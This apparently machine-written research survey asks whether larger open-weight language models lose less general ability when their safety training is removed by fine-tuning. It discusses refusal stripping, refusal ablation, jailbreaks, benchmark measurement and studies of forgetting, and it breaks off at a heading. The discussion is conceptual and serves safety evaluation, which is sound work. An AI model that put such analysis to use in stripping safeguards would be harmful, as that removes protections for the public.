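# Model scale and the capability cost of fine-tuning away safety training

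## What safety training is, and how the cost of removing it is measured

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what it produces, and their count is the model's scale: an 8B model has 8 billion of them, a 70B model 70 billion. (Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one, so these models have a total count and a smaller active count.)

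Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones, usually with a stock sentence or two. Jain and colleagues studied small models trained on artificial data and checked their results on 7B and 8B Llama models. They found that safety training changes the weights very little, and that the change mostly affects how the model processes unsafe requests. The model therefore probably keeps the knowledge it would need to give a harmful answer.

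A company that serves a model only through its own interface can filter inputs and outputs, and can cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because anyone can download, run and alter the weights (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning may change every weight, or it may leave the originals fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Training an adapter, most often LoRA, takes much less computing power.

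Stripping a model means deliberately removing its refusals by changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning works on Meta's Llama 2. Refusal ablation suppresses refusals without further training, by editing the weights or the model's internal activations. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusals without changing the weights.

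Fine-tuning a model on one thing can make it lose abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting. Stripping away a model's safety training by fine-tuning may therefore remove more than its refusals. The capability cost is the general ability a model loses when stripped, measured against the same model before stripping. If this cost falls as scale rises, the strongest open-weight models also lose the least when stripped, and experiments on small models, which are far cheaper to run, overstate the damage to large ones.

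### The tests

Most measurements of general ability come from multiple-choice exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard one, MMLU. It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Expert performance is estimated, partly by guesswork, at about 89.8%. GPT-3 with 175B parameters scored 43.9%, while the versions with up to 13B scored at chance. This matters when comparing model sizes, because MMLU cannot show how much fine-tuning has damaged a model that already scored at chance.

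By 2024, the leading models were scoring 86% to 87% on MMLU, close enough together that the test barely separated them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, suspected that faulty questions were part of the reason. Their replacement has 12,032 questions that require more reasoning and offer up to ten options each (9.47 on average), so guessing scores little more than 10%. It separates models better. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Scores also depend less on how the prompt is worded, moving by about 2 points across 24 wordings, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. A swing of 4 or 5 points would hide a modest capability cost if the models were tested with different prompts before and after their safety training was removed.

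HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), tests common sense. The model has to pick the most likely of four continuations of a short passage. The three wrong ones are machine-written text that the researchers selected because it fooled other models. The test set has 10,000 items. Random guessing again scores 25%, and people score 95.6%.

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry are close to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. Li and colleagues reported 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold such knowledge, describes a version with 3,668. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but Li and colleagues caution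 that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

A model's score can depend as much on how its answers are extracted as on the questions. On MMLU-Pro, the grading program searches the model's written reasoning for a stated choice and picks an option at random if it finds none. A stripped model that had only become less consistent in formatting its answers would then appear to have lost knowledge. On WMDP, Dombrowski and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply, which yields an answer even where the model would have refused. This also avoids a second distortion, since a safety-trained model that refuses some questions gets too low a starting score, and stripping can then appear to improve its capability. Such effects can be large. In *Certifying Compressed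 Language Models*, Singh (2026) reports that changing the extraction rule moved one unaltered model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Multiple-choice exams also don't test writing, so some studies have another language model grade free-form answers to harmless prompts. These grades can diverge from exam scores. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied models after compression, which saves memory by, for instance, storing the weights less precisely. The compressed models did significantly worse at free-form answers even where their accuracy was close to the original's. Exams would probably miss a similar decline after safety training is removed, because they don't test free-form writing in either case.

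Whether the refusals are gone is a separate measurement. The simplest version is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Its weakness is that a model can comply with rubbish. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 answers for harmfulness and compared several automatic graders with them. A program that only looked for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own measure, StrongREJECT, uses 313 harmful requests and a language model as grader:

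score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. This grader overrated answers by only about 0.01 on average, but overratings and underratings partly cancel in that average. Its average absolute error was about 0.08. StrongREJECT scores reflect both willingness and ability, but they are a poor measure of lost capability because Souly and colleagues chose requests simple enough for moderately capable models. A model stripped of its safety training could still score high after becoming much worse at harder tasks.

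Some studies combine capability and compliance in one measure. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply WMDP accuracy by compliance rate to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability. They define the safety gap as the difference in that product between the model as released and the same model stripped of its safety training. In an invented example, a model has 70% accuracy and 10% compliance before stripping, and 68% and 95% after. The product rises from 0.07 to about 0.65, and the two-point loss of accuracy barely affects it. A safety gap that widens with scale could reflect larger models knowing more, so it is not evidence that they lose less capability when stripped.

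For each model and method, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most harmful stripped version among those that lost at most 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score. Without this cap, some models look harmful on StrongREJECT although they have too little ability left to do much harm. But the cap also excludes versions with larger losses from the headline results, so those results can't show the full capability cost. MMLU-Pro seems to be a fair stand-in for general ability, at least for large losses. When it fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

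### Points, shares and errors

Whether a larger model loses less capability than a smaller one can depend on how the loss is calculated. Suppose that removing safety training takes an 8B model from 60% to 54% on a four-option test, and a 70B model from 80% to 76%. The 70B model lost fewer percentage points (4, against 6 for the 8B model), but its error rate rose by a larger proportion (20%, against 15%).

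| Measure of loss (invented scores) | 8B: 60% → 54% | 70B: 80% → 76% | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 6 | 4 | 70B |
| Share of the starting score lost | 10% | 5% | 70B |
| Share lost after correction for guessing | 17% | 7% | 70B |
| Rise in the error rate | 15% | 20% | 8B |
| Fall in the odds of a right answer | 22% | 21% | about equal |

The 70B model loses fewer points than the 8B model (4 against 6) and half as large a share of its original score (5% against 10%). But its wrong answers increase by a larger proportion, from 20 to 24 per hundred (20%), while the 8B model's increase from 40 to 46 (15%). The odds of a right answer fall by nearly the same proportion in both models, from 1.5 to 1.17 for the 8B model and from 4 to 3.17 for the 70B model.

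A model that guesses at random on a four-option test scores 25% on average, so only the part of a score above 25 reflects ability. The score corrected for guessing is therefore (score − 25) / 75. This turns 60% and 54% into 46.7% and 38.7%, and 80% and 76% into 73.3% and 68%. The correction makes every relative loss larger, especially for models that score near chance. A fall from 30% to 27.5% is 8% of the raw score but half of the score above chance. Without the correction, a comparison that includes very small models can understate how much capability they lose.

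These measures suit different purposes. The score after stripping measures what a model can still do. By that standard the 70B model is ahead regardless of how much it lost, since its 76% is well above the 60% the 8B model scored before stripping. The share lost, corrected for guessing, is a better measure of whether scale protects ability. The error rate is useful when scores are near the top, where even doubling the number of mistakes lowers the score by only a few points. A claim that larger models lose less is much stronger if it holds under more than one measure.

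Work on jailbreaks generally uses the relative measure. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defined the "jailbreak tax" as the fraction of a model's baseline usefulness that is lost when a prompt gets past its refusals. The baseline is the original model, before any training or instruction to refuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compared Anthropic models of increasing capability on five benchmarks. On two of them, accuracy under jailbreaks rose with capability, but the relative loss did not fall at every step because the starting scores rose faster.

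### How small a loss a test can detect

When a test has few questions, finding no drop in score is weak evidence that the model lost no capability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. A score p on n questions then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 80% on a 100-question test, that is 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The difference between two independent runs of that size has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the test can't reliably detect a 2-point loss.

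The number of questions needed to catch a loss d follows from the same reasoning:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of size d (80% power). With p at 0.8 and d at 0.02, n is about 6,300 questions per model. The full MMLU has enough questions, but a 1,000-question subset can reliably detect only losses of about 5 points or more.

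Pairing, in which the stripped model and the original answer the same questions, reduces the number of questions needed. A question that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference between their scores, so the noise depends on the share of questions on which the result changed. That share replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. Among compressed models, Singh found a typical share of 14% on MMLU. At that rate the number needed drops from 6,300 to about 2,750, and at 5% it would be under 1,000. These figures are illustrations, because fine-tuning may well change more answers than compression does. Pairing also requires each model's result on every question, which can't be reconstructed from two published totals.

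The same arithmetic applies to the 560-question subset of MMLU-Pro that Hossain and colleagues use. For a model that starts at 50%, their 10% cap allows a loss of up to 5 points. An unpaired comparison on 560 questions can reliably detect a loss of at least about 8 points. A paired comparison can detect a loss of at least about 4.4 points if 14% of answers change.

Even with a large test, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Singh recommends choosing a margin in advance and testing whether the difference is smaller than that. Showing that a model is within 2 points of its original on MMLU takes 2,164 paired questions at the typical rate of changed answers, or 7,727 unpaired ones. Both counts assume that the true difference is zero. (The paired count is below 2,750 because the procedure uses one-sided tests.) Two models can also have the same accuracy but get different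 questions right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons Singh collected in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original.

Testing whether the capability loss changes with scale is even harder, because it means comparing two losses, each of which is a difference between two noisy scores. Distinguishing the 6-point loss of the hypothetical 8B model from the 4-point loss of the 70B one, with the same 80% power, takes about 16,300 questions per model if all four runs are independent, which is more than MMLU has. Comparing each fine-tuned model's answers with its original's, question by question, reduces this to about 5,500, if 14% of answers again change.

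Adding questions to the test does not reduce the variation between one stripping run and the next. Fine-tuning depends partly on chance, such as the order in which the examples arrive, so two runs on the same model can produce different results. The nearest measurement again comes from compression, where Singh found that drawing a new random sample of the text used to tune the process reversed the ranking of two methods in 5 of 8 comparisons. A study that strips one 8B model and one 70B model, once each, cannot separate this chance variation from an effect of scale.

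## Controlled experiments on forgetting and model size

Researchers isolate the effect of size by taking several models that differ mainly in scale, fine-tuning them on the same data and measuring what each one loses. These experiments used ordinary material such as scientific papers, emails, translations and mathematics. The results are relevant to fine-tuning away safety training, even though the experiments did not aim to remove refusals, because both involve continued training on a narrow set of examples.

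The idea that larger models forget less predates current chatbots. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021), larger models forgot less over sequences of 5 and 15 varied tasks, and so did models pretrained on more diverse text. The usual reference, *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022), studied image-processing ResNets and transformers, the design behind language models. Large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and their resistance improved steadily as the model and its pretraining dataset grew.

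Even in controlled experiments, parameter count probably does not fully explain how much a model forgets. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that a network's width, the number of units in each layer, has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. Wider networks forgot less than deeper ones with the same number of parameters, according to the summary in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024).

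### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, expressed the trend as a formula. They pretrained five models of the same general design, with 41M, 109M, 334M, 665M and 1.27B parameters, on roughly 100 tokens of text per parameter. Then they fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 12 kinds of text, including arXiv papers, Enron emails, computer code and Wikipedia, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. They also mixed in pretraining text at five levels, for a total of 1,500 runs. For each run, they used the version of the model that best predicted unseen text of the kind it was fine-tuned on.

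Their measure of forgetting is the pretraining loss. This is the average of −log(probability), where the probability is the one the model gives to the token that actually comes next in held-out pretraining text. A lower loss means better prediction, so the loss rises when a model forgets. The formula is:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

- N is the model's number of parameters. The exponent α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81 depending on the kind of text, so doubling the model's size cuts the middle term by 20% to 43%.
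- D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data. With more data the model trains for longer before it reaches its best point, and drifts further from where it started. The exponent β ranges from 0.10 to 0.48.
- p is the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture (from 0% to 5% in these runs), and B expresses how much that text helps.
- A sets the overall level of forgetting for each kind of text.
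- E is a constant of 0.05 or 0.06 that applies at every size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Pretraining ends with very small steps, and fine-tuning at a higher, constant rate undoes part of the benefit.

For arXiv papers the fitted values are A = 1523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens of papers and no pretraining text in the mixture, the predicted rise in loss is:

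41M model: 1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 = 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68

1.27B model: 1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 1,270,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 = 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11

A rise of 0.68 means the model assigns the correct next token about half the probability it did before, on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.11 means about 10% less. The larger model is 31 times the size of the smaller one, and its middle term is about one-thirteenth as large.

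Mixing in a little pretraining text greatly reduces the predicted forgetting. At p = 1%, the factor (1 + B × p) is 6.44, which has the same effect in the formula as making the model more than six times larger. The predicted rises shrink to 0.22 for the 41M model and 0.07 for the 1.27B model. For a set of mathematics exercises that differed a lot from the pretraining text, B is 9,135, so the same 1% is equivalent to a 92-fold increase in size. The extra text hardly affected how well the models learned the new material.

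Bethune and colleagues also report that smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, while larger ones kept more. The figure seems to refer to training effort, so it does not mean that a model lost 80% of its ability. Because pretraining has diminishing returns, a modest rise in loss can put a model back where it was early in its training. The 80% figure also seems to come from arXiv runs with 1% pretraining text in the mixture. If so, the smallest models lost a great deal of progress even with that protection. The larger models lost a smaller share of their progress, but that share had taken more computing time to produce.

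The formula's predictions were off by 0.49% on average. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to models of up to 334M parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the results of the two larger models on larger datasets to within 0.83%. That error is less impressive than it sounds because it is a share of the whole loss after fine-tuning, most of which is the loss before fine-tuning, and the formula takes that as given. If the whole loss were 3, for example, an error of 0.83% would be 0.025, or half of the 0.05 that depends on the 1.27B model's size in the worked example. A version that leaves out the starting loss altogether still has an error of only 1.05%. The downward trend from 41M to 1.27B looks solid, but the exact amounts near the top of the range are less certain.

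Extending the formula to the model sizes that matter for stripping safety training is speculative. For the same 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, it gives a rise of about 0.073 for an 8B model and 0.063 for a 70B model. The constant E makes up most of both figures. If the formula held at these sizes, an 8B model would already have most of the protection that size can give, and a 70B model would have little further advantage.

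### The opposite result

The main evidence against the trend comes from *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which found that forgetting got worse as models grew from about 1B to 7B parameters. Most of the experiments used BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual open-weight models. The team fine-tuned the 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B and 7.1B versions on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying a text and composing a headline, testing them along the way on MMLU, six reasoning tests and RACE, a set of school reading exams with four options per question.

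Their forgetting measure is the share of the starting score that a model lost, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU it rose with size, from 9.5% for the 1.1B model to 18.4% for the 7.1B model. But random guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and RACE, and correcting for that changes the result:

| BLOOMZ model | MMLU, start → end | Share above chance lost | RACE, start → end | Share above chance lost |
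|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | all | 36.8 → 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | all | 42.7 → 30.1 | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | all | 48.3 → 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 92% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 66% |

On MMLU, all four models ended at or very near chance. The 1.1B model started only 2 points above chance, so it had little accuracy to lose, while the 7.1B model started 8 points above and lost nearly all of that margin. Luo and colleagues point out that the final scores were similar and close to guessing, and suggest that this may explain the trend. RACE is more informative because the models stayed above chance. Between the 1.1B and 7.1B models, the uncorrected measure of forgetting on RACE rose from 18% to 27%, but the share of above-chance accuracy lost fell from 81% to 66%.

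This is weak evidence that larger models forget less. On the reasoning tests, which have two to five answer options and an average chance score of about 37%, the losses corrected for chance show no pattern with size (50%, 29%, 47% and 44%, from the smallest model to the largest). On RACE, the larger of two models from another family, mT0, lost more of its score above chance (66% for the 3.7B model and 55% for the 1.2B model). Luo and colleagues also tested only one task order. Still, the 7.1B BLOOMZ model had the highest score of the four in all three categories after fine-tuning, although it lost more points than the 1.1B model in each.

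The same experiments also compare two models of the same size. LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, so it lost all of its measurable ability. Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA 7B after general instruction tuning, fell from 39.3% to 29.9% and kept about a third of its margin above chance. On MMLU, this difference in earlier training mattered more than the whole range of model sizes in the table.

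### Parameters trained and parameters in the model

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) started from Luo and colleagues' main finding, that models with more parameters forget more, and tested whether training fewer parameters would reduce forgetting. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned one model, the 7B chat version of Llama 2, with LoRA adapters of different sizes. One dataset contained instructions and answers, and the other contained news articles published after the model's release.

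Kalajdzievski found that forgetting increased with the number of adapter parameters and training steps. The parameter count in this scaling law covers only the parameters that fine-tuning changes, and the model has 7B parameters throughout. The result therefore can't show whether a 70B model forgets more or less than a 7B one, so it doesn't contradict the scaling law from Bethune and colleagues, which also includes a parameter count.

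Smaller adapters did little to prevent forgetting either. Forgetting increased almost linearly with how well the model had learned the new data (a linear fit accounts for 94.5% of the variation on the instruction data and 97.4% on the news). Adapter size made little difference to this relationship, so an adapter that forgot less had mostly learned less.

Adapters complicate comparisons between model sizes. At a given rank, which the user chooses, an adapter grows in proportion to the width of the weight matrix it modifies, but the matrix grows with the square of its width. An adapter of rank 8 has 0.4% as many parameters as a square matrix of width 4,096 and 0.2% as many as one of width 8,192. A study that uses the same rank for every model therefore trains fewer parameters relative to model size in the larger ones. If the larger models forget less, this may be part of the reason.

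Kalajdzievski also gives an example of average accuracy changing much less than individual answers. After fine-tuning on 6,400 instruction examples, the model's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of them. In some of the other 32.8%, one wrong answer probably replaced another, so 32.8% is an upper limit on the share of results that flipped between right and wrong. At that limit, a paired comparison would need about 6,400 questions to detect a 2-point loss reliably, compared with about 2,750 at the 14% flip rate that Singh found typical of compressed models.

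### How much pretraining the model has had

Bethune and colleagues gave all their models a similar amount of pretraining per parameter, so their results don't show what happens when a small model has had far more. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, varied size and pretraining separately. They start from the premise that a model can store only a limited amount of information, which earlier work puts at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A small model trained on a huge amount of text may have used most of this capacity, and then has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

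Marek and colleagues first held model size fixed. They pretrained 6M-parameter models for different lengths of time and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The longer the pretraining, the more English the model forgot. In one comparison, between a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, they added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text similar to its pretraining data. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish with no loss of English, while the heavily trained one could do so only by losing some English.

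They then varied model size and stopped pretraining each model at the same loss. The larger models forgot less, both with and without the penalty, and also when the models went from educational web text to mathematics. The penalty had a much larger effect than size and removed most of the forgetting. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning also reduced forgetting but required more training steps. Most of these models had at most 46M parameters, so on their own the results would be weak evidence about an 8B or a 70B model.

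Stopping at the same loss is a clean experimental design, but developers don't build model families that way. Marek and colleagues note that some small models have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 7 to 20 that makes the best use of a fixed training budget. If a developer trains an 8B and a 70B model on the same text, the 8B model gets about nine times as many tokens per parameter. Any advantage of the 70B model then comes from both its size and its lighter pretraining. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of the two loses less, but it matters for predictions, because a large model with very long pretraining could forget more than its size suggests.

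The pretraining method also affects forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares standard pretraining with a method that favors weights that tolerate small changes. For the same amount of new learning, models pretrained with this method forgot less, although their pretraining loss was similar or worse. The advantage did not shrink in larger models.

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied how much early training hinders later learning, which is the reverse of forgetting. They trained small image networks first on randomly labelled pictures and then on correctly labelled ones. Wide networks fully recovered from the bad start, but narrow ones never did. By the end, networks of all sizes tended to score low on the random labels, so the wide networks had not succeeded by retaining what they learned first.

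Harwani and Zheng then pretrained language models with 100M, 500M and 1B parameters, using more data for the larger ones. At all three sizes, models that started on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started on English. Extra parameters may therefore help less when training data grows with them.

### The amount of fine-tuning data

Forgetting also depends heavily on how much new data the model trains on. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models to translate between certain languages, then tested them on language combinations left out of the fine-tuning. They compared a translation model at 0.2B and 0.6B parameters, and the general-purpose model Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 7B. In both pairs the larger model forgot less.

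With 117,000 sentence pairs of training data, most models forgot very little. With 54 million, forgetting was much worse, and the translation models' scores on some languages fell almost to zero. The two datasets also differed in quality, so Liu and Niehues drew samples of different sizes from the larger one. At 12,000 sentences per language pair, the scores barely changed. Forgetting appeared at 120,000 and became severe at 1.2 million. They conclude that forgetting depends on the size of the model relative to the amount of data.

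Llama 3 8B was an exception. Even on the small dataset, it got much worse at translating between two languages that it had only seen paired with English. It answered in the right language 85.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 22.1% afterwards. When Liu and Niehues repeated the fine-tuning with instructions written in the target language, it did so 82.0% of the time, and its translations were better than the original model's. Most of the apparent loss had come from answering in the wrong language, which a test of translation quality would count as lost skill.

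They also found that LoRA adapters caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning in the 7B model. Marek and colleagues tested a 205M model, which learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones people use in practice. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead compared almost 30 post-trained models with the versions they came from. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the additional training and incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Newly learned answers therefore can't cancel out forgotten ones, as they can in an average score.

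Larger models forgot marginally less after further pretraining on code or mathematics, and they also forgot less after instruction tuning. Reasoning training on a small dataset is the closest case to a short fine-tuning run that removes safety training. Harmon and colleagues compared 7B, 14B and 32B models after such reasoning training and found minimal forgetting at all three sizes, with slightly less in the larger models. After reasoning training on large datasets, they found that no single factor, including size, explained the results. Some of the heavily trained models also put their answers inside program code or ignored the requested format, so some of the measured forgetting may have been a failure to extract the answer.

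### What carries over to stripping

Fine-tuning runs that remove refusals are usually far shorter than the runs in most of these experiments. Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts that cutting the arXiv data from 30 million tokens to 300,000, the smallest amount they tested, lowers the rise in loss from 0.68 to 0.22 for the 41M model and from 0.11 to 0.07 for the 1.27B model. The gap between the two models shrinks from 0.57 to 0.14, and only about a sixth of the 1.27B model's remaining rise depends on size.

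Stripping also differs in what the model has to learn. A model that learns Spanish must store a lot of new information, and spare capacity helps. Jain and colleagues found that safety training changes the weights very little, so undoing it may not take much capacity. If so, a large model's spare capacity would matter less in stripping than it did in these experiments.

A short run can still do damage. Kalajdzievski's model changed up to a third of its answers after 6,400 examples, and Llama 3 8B started to answer in the wrong language after training on the smaller translation dataset. The learning rate and the choice of data can cause more damage than a larger model size prevents. If a 70B model loses far less capability than an 8B model after a short run to remove safety training, it is worth checking whether the adapter's rank, the learning rate or the amount of pretraining explains the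 difference before attributing it to size.

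## Why size might protect a model's abilities, and why it might not

One way to picture fine-tuning is as a short move across a landscape. Each position is a setting of the model's weights, and the height of the ground is the pretraining loss. Pretraining ends near the bottom of a valley, where the ground is almost level. The damage from fine-tuning then depends on how far it moves the weights and how sharply the ground curves upward in that direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* expresses this as an approximation for small changes:

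rise in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

Halving the distance the weights move cuts the rise in loss to a quarter, and halving the curvature cuts it to a half. If larger models lose less ability when their safety training is fine-tuned away, the likely reasons are that their weights move less or that the loss curves less in the direction the weights move.

### Width and interference

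Wider models may have more room for changes that don't interfere with each other. Suppose fine-tuning changes how one weight matrix responds to inputs that point in a certain direction. The side effect on any other input is proportional to the overlap between the two directions (the cosine of the angle between them). In a space with d dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of about 1/√d. That is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 (Llama 3 8B) and 0.011 at 8,192 (Llama 3 70B), so doubling the width reduces the typical overlap by 29%.

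But the directions a language model uses are not random. A harmful request and a harmless one may share a language, a grammar and a topic, and overlap that comes from shared meaning need not shrink as the model gets wider. A wider model probably also represents more features. If the number of features grows in proportion to width, each pair interferes less, but the total interference with any one feature (the sum of the squared overlaps) stays the same.

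*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* tested the effect of width on actual tasks. In one experiment, small networks learned to read handwritten digits at five angles of rotation, one angle after another. As the width rose from 32 to 2,048 units, average forgetting fell from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. The wider networks also learned each new angle slightly better, so learning less does not explain why they forgot less. Making the networks deeper instead of wider made no difference or made forgetting worse.

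The paper's explanation involves gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. When a network takes one small training step on a new task:

change in the old task's loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (old gradient · new gradient)

The product is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular, and the angles between them were closer to 90 degrees in the wider networks. These gradients came from real tasks, so this result partly answers the objection about random directions. Capacity alone can't be the explanation, because the paper describes two types of model that can represent exactly the same functions, yet on the same pair of tasks one type forgets nothing while the other can forget.

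The benefit is small relative to the increase in width. A 64-fold increase cut forgetting by 28%, or about 5% per doubling. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, derived an upper limit on how much a network's outputs change on old tasks. The limit is proportional to width^−β, so each doubling lowers it by the same percentage but a smaller absolute amount. They assumed without proof that wider networks move less far from their starting weights, and estimated β from measurements of that distance. β was 0.311 for rotated digits and 0.12 for pictures of clothing, so doubling the width shortens the move by 19% and 8%, respectively. They tested widths of up to 65,536 and found the diminishing returns their theory predicts.

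Their limit also grows with the number of layers. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and the 8B version has 32, so the larger model's extra depth could offset some of the benefit of its greater width.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks of practical width benefit at all. In theory, a very wide network can learn a new task while each weight barely changes, which keeps its existing features intact. This is called lazy training. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), extra width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that weights still changed a lot in networks wider than those used in practice, and that training to high accuracy increased forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that width does help when training is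 lazy and stops early. A short run that strips safety training is closer to that case than a long one, but the measurements on small image networks are weak evidence of how a 70B language model behaves.

### The share of the model that an adapter trains

For a square weight matrix of width d, the ratio of a rank-r adapter's parameters to the matrix's is 2r/d, so at a fixed rank this ratio halves when the width doubles. The adapter can change the matrix's output along only r of its d dimensions. A larger model might therefore lose less of its abilities because the adapter can change a smaller part of it.

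The number of trained parameters doesn't limit how far they move the model, which weakens this explanation. Even a rank-1 adapter can make a very large change along its one direction. Kalajdzievski found that adapter size made little difference to forgetting once he accounted for how much the model had learned. Bethune and colleagues trained all the weights and still found less forgetting in larger models, so the adapter's share of the parameters cannot have caused their trend.

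A study that trains adapters can test whether their share of the model's parameters matters by doubling the adapter rank whenever the model's width doubles, which keeps that share constant. If the larger model's advantage then disappears, it came from the experimental setup.

### How deep refusals go

The small weight changes that Jain and colleagues found suggest that refusing may be a shallow behavior that depends on only a small part of what the model has learned. If a small change is enough to remove refusals, the distance in the approximation is short at every scale. For example, if removing refusals moved a model's weights a tenth as far as teaching it a new language, the loss would rise a hundredth as much at the same curvature.

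If this is right, every model should lose little capability, and scale should have little effect. Any difference between sizes would also be very hard to measure. If an 8B model lost 1 point and a 70B model lost half a point, detecting the difference reliably would take about 31,000 questions per model, more than twice the size of MMLU, even if stripping the safety training changed the result on only 5% of them. Finding no difference between sizes is therefore weak support for the idea. A large loss in an 8B model after gentle fine-tuning would be stronger evidence against it.

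The run has to be gentle because fine-tuning can change a model more than the task requires. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained four 1B models on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. Among runs that fitted the conversations equally well, higher learning rates produced models that scored lower on six general tests and whose internal representations had turned further away from the original model's. This seems to happen because a larger step changes the representations roughly in proportion to its size, while the gain on the new data grows more slowly. Removing even a shallow behavior can therefore damage a model's abilities if the learning rate is too high, and a difference between an 8B and a 70B model may partly reflect how well the chosen rate suited each.

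Refusals may also be harder to remove from some models than from others. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 135M-parameter models that saw some of their later training data during pretraining kept more of what the later stages taught them after further fine-tuning on something else. If the same is true of refusals, removing them from a model that saw refusal examples in pretraining may take a larger change. The model could then lose more capability for a reason unrelated to scale.

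### Flat and sharp landscapes

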